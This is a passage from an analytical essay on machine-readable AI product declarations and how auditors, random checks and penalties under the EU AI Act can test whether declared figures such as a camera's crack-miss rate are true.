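| The supplier tested a different model | Misses it | Finds it if the results differ | Only if the models differ enough |
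| The supplier chose housings with obvious cracks | Misses it | Misses it | Probably finds it |
| The classifier trained on the test photographs | Misses it | Misses it | Probably finds it |
| The technicians left out hairline cracks they had not noticed | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only with a better way of detecting cracks |
| The factory changes its plastic after the audit | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it until the next test |

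Rerunning the test on the same photographs takes little work and rules out the simplest kinds of fraud. However, it checks the supplier's arithmetic without checking the supplier's choices, such as which photographs to use. An honest auditor could correctly confirm the figure of 4 in 2,000, and the camera could still miss one cracked housing in a hundred on the production line.

A new test can reveal this, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the true miss rate is 1 per cent instead of the declared 0.2 per cent. An auditor who tests 300 new cracked housings might reject the declaration if the camera misses 3 or more. An honest supplier would fail this test about 2 per cent of the time, but the dishonest one would pass it about 42 per cent of the time. If the auditor instead tests 1,000 housings and rejects the declaration at 6 or more misses, an honest supplier would still fail about 2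 per cent of the time, but the dishonest one would pass only about 7 per cent of the time. Finding 1,000 cracked housings is a lot of work on a line that makes mostly good ones.

Wasi and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the auditor should do. In the main text, independent auditors can repeat evaluations on the same test data, identified by a fingerprint. In an appendix, auditors can issue statements that refer to the same fingerprints, which allows cross-checking "without re-running full evaluations". The second procedure is much weaker because it can show that the auditor and the supplier had the same files, but not that the files support the reported figure.

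The worked example for the résumé software would make even the stronger procedure difficult. It gives the test set's name, region and size but no fingerprint, so an auditor who receives 50,000 records cannot confirm from the manifest that they are the right ones. The entry for the third-party report gives a type and a fingerprint but not the auditor's name, the date or the scope of the audit. The signing key belongs to the provider. These omissions are in an illustration and would be simple to fix, but a buyer who saw "third_party_report" in a signed file might easily assume that an auditor had confirmed the accuracy figures, even though the report could be about data retention.

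The signature is useful for more than detecting edits. Wasi and colleagues argue that it makes false claims "provable rather than merely disputable". If an auditor reruns the camera's test and counts 40 misses, the supplier cannot claim that the declaration always listed 40 or that it referred to another model. This works only if the declaration identifies the model by its fingerprint. A product name and version number might satisfy the AI Act's requirement for an unambiguous reference, but a supplier can replace the network and keep the old name.

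The maintenance agent's declared figures are harder to check by rerunning the test. The auditor needs the simulated factory as well as the logs, and the company that hosts the language model may have changed or withdrawn it since the test. The model's replies also vary, so a rerun will give a slightly different number. If the supplier reported no needless orders and the rerun produces 3 in 3,000 cases, the auditor has to decide whether the difference is due to chance or the declaration was false. If the supplier has kept a full record of each case, the auditor can at least check whether the supplier judged the original orders correctly.

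### Missing information and false information

A reader can find missing information by looking at the file, but finding false information requires a test, a leak or a second source. Surveys of published documents therefore mostly measure completeness, and a document can score highly even if every figure in it is wrong.

Machine-readable declarations for the interfaces of AI services are largely incomplete. API Evangelist's *EU AI Act* describes an industry with "almost nothing machine-readable to show" to the new law. In the site's catalogue, 3.9 per cent of the industry publishes interfaces for consent and identity, and 2.6 per cent covers idempotency (whether a repeated request takes effect twice). These figures come from one catalogue and count only information in a form it recognises. A provider may explain in its documentation how it handles a duplicate order, which helps a programmer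 but not an agent.

Labels for AI products are similar. Wasi and colleagues mention labels from the software company Omnissa, which disclose a product's model type, provider and data sources. They also mention the model cards that the health-care group CHAI promotes for hospitals. They conclude that most existing labels are written for people and lack a standard structure and version numbers. A hospital can read such a card when it buys a tool, but its software cannot later check whether the card still describes the installed version.

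The best evidence so far on false information concerns the most basic line of a declaration, the name of the model. Nearly half of the reseller endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested failed a fingerprint check. But unofficial resellers have an obvious motive to substitute a cheaper model, so it would be wrong to apply this rate to the established providers, whose reputation depends on the name.

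Some entries in a declaration are too vague to be false. The industrial template gives "0.96848" as an example of a training result without naming the measure, so nobody could refute the number or use it. If such a field counts as complete, providers have a reason to be vague, since a precise claim can turn out to be wrong.

The consequences of an omission depend on how the reader's software handles it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a false "read-only" hint could lead to users losing files. If the hint is missing, the client should assume that the tool might delete or change data, so users only have to give an unnecessary confirmation. An AI declaration could work the same way. If the camera's file has no entry for oily parts, the line's controller could send every oily part to manual inspection. The supplier would then have a commercial reason to test the camera on oily parts and fill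 in the entry.

To test a read-only hint, a tester can run the tool on a copy of the files in a closed environment, record its network traffic, and compare the files before and after. If the tool has deleted something, the hint is false. If nothing has changed, the tester has learned only about those calls, because the tool might behave differently with other inputs or after its next update.

### Mandatory formats and box-ticking

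Legal and purchasing requirements seem to get files published, as they did with software bills of materials. European payment law required banks to open standard interfaces, and they did. API Evangelist says that Remote ID, a rule for drones, produced machine-readable interfaces because it required machine-readable information. It contrasts this with the Machinery Regulation, which requires a technical file and results in one. The AI Act "compels no API", so the low percentages in API Evangelist's catalogue are to be expected.

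It is less clear that a mandatory format makes companies more honest, though it plausibly might. In free text, a supplier that needed four attempts to pass its acceptance test can leave out the first three. If the file requires the number of attempts, the supplier has to write "4" or lie. Many people who would omit an awkward fact are reluctant to sign a false statement, and a lawyer would warn them against it. Fixed fields also make declarations easier to compare, so a camera with a declared miss rate ten times lower than every competitor's would attract attention.

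The objection is that companies will treat the form as a box-ticking exercise. In an invented example, 60 of 100 camera suppliers publish a miss rate, and 3 of these figures are false. A new law then requires all 100 to publish one. Many of the other 40 have never run a proper test, and 12 of them enter a flattering guess. Buyers gain 28 accurate figures, but the number of false ones rises from 3 to 15. Buyers also lose a useful warning, because those 12 suppliers used to leave the field blank and now look like the others.

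Wasi and colleagues favour standard manifests but take this risk seriously. They cite research suggesting that poorly designed mandates can produce strategic behaviour instead of safer products, and recommend using incentives such as purchasing criteria as well as legal duties. They also expect some developers to optimise their systems for the declared measures without reducing the real risk. Their first remedy is to require each provider to explain its choice of measure. This helps if an expert reads the explanation, but a company can give plausible reasons for a measure it chose because its system scored well.

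Two other proposed remedies are stronger. A certifier could withdraw a certificate if monitoring data from actual use differ from the declared values, and outsiders could make random checks on the live system. Withdrawal works only if the monitoring data are reliable. For the camera, the data would have to come from the factory's manual inspections, because the classifier's output does not include the cracks it misses. Random checks come close to testing on new housings. They are expensive, but the auditor does not have to check everyone.

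The number of checks needed depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a supplier can earn an extra €100,000 by declaring a miss rate of 0.2 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. If an authority tests one declaration in 50, using 1,000 new housings, it has about a 1.9 per cent chance of catching this supplier. The penalty must then exceed €5.4 million to make the false declaration unprofitable on average. If the authority tests one declaration in five, a penalty of about €540,000 is enough. The Omnibus limits fines on small mid-cap companies (those just above the medium-sized category) to a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Authorities therefore cannot make up for rare checks by imposing large fines on these companies, though losing customers might hurt them more than the fine.

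The original Act empowered the Commission to impose a standard template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The European Union recently removed this power so that providers can design plans to suit their organisations, and asked the Commission to provide guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This reduces the temptation to fill in a form without thinking, but authorities may have to compare plans written in different formats.

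The same legislators also adopted a rule that does not rely on documents. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if this is a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the Omnibus's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider cannot comply just by declaring that its system has a filter, because a filter that users can easily get around is inadequate.

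A regulator can write such a rule when the harm is recognisable and outsiders can try to produce it themselves. Cracked valve housings also meet these conditions if the buyer has access to the camera. Giving the buyer a right to choose the test housings would then probably do more to make the declared miss rate accurate than requiring the declaration to include that rate.
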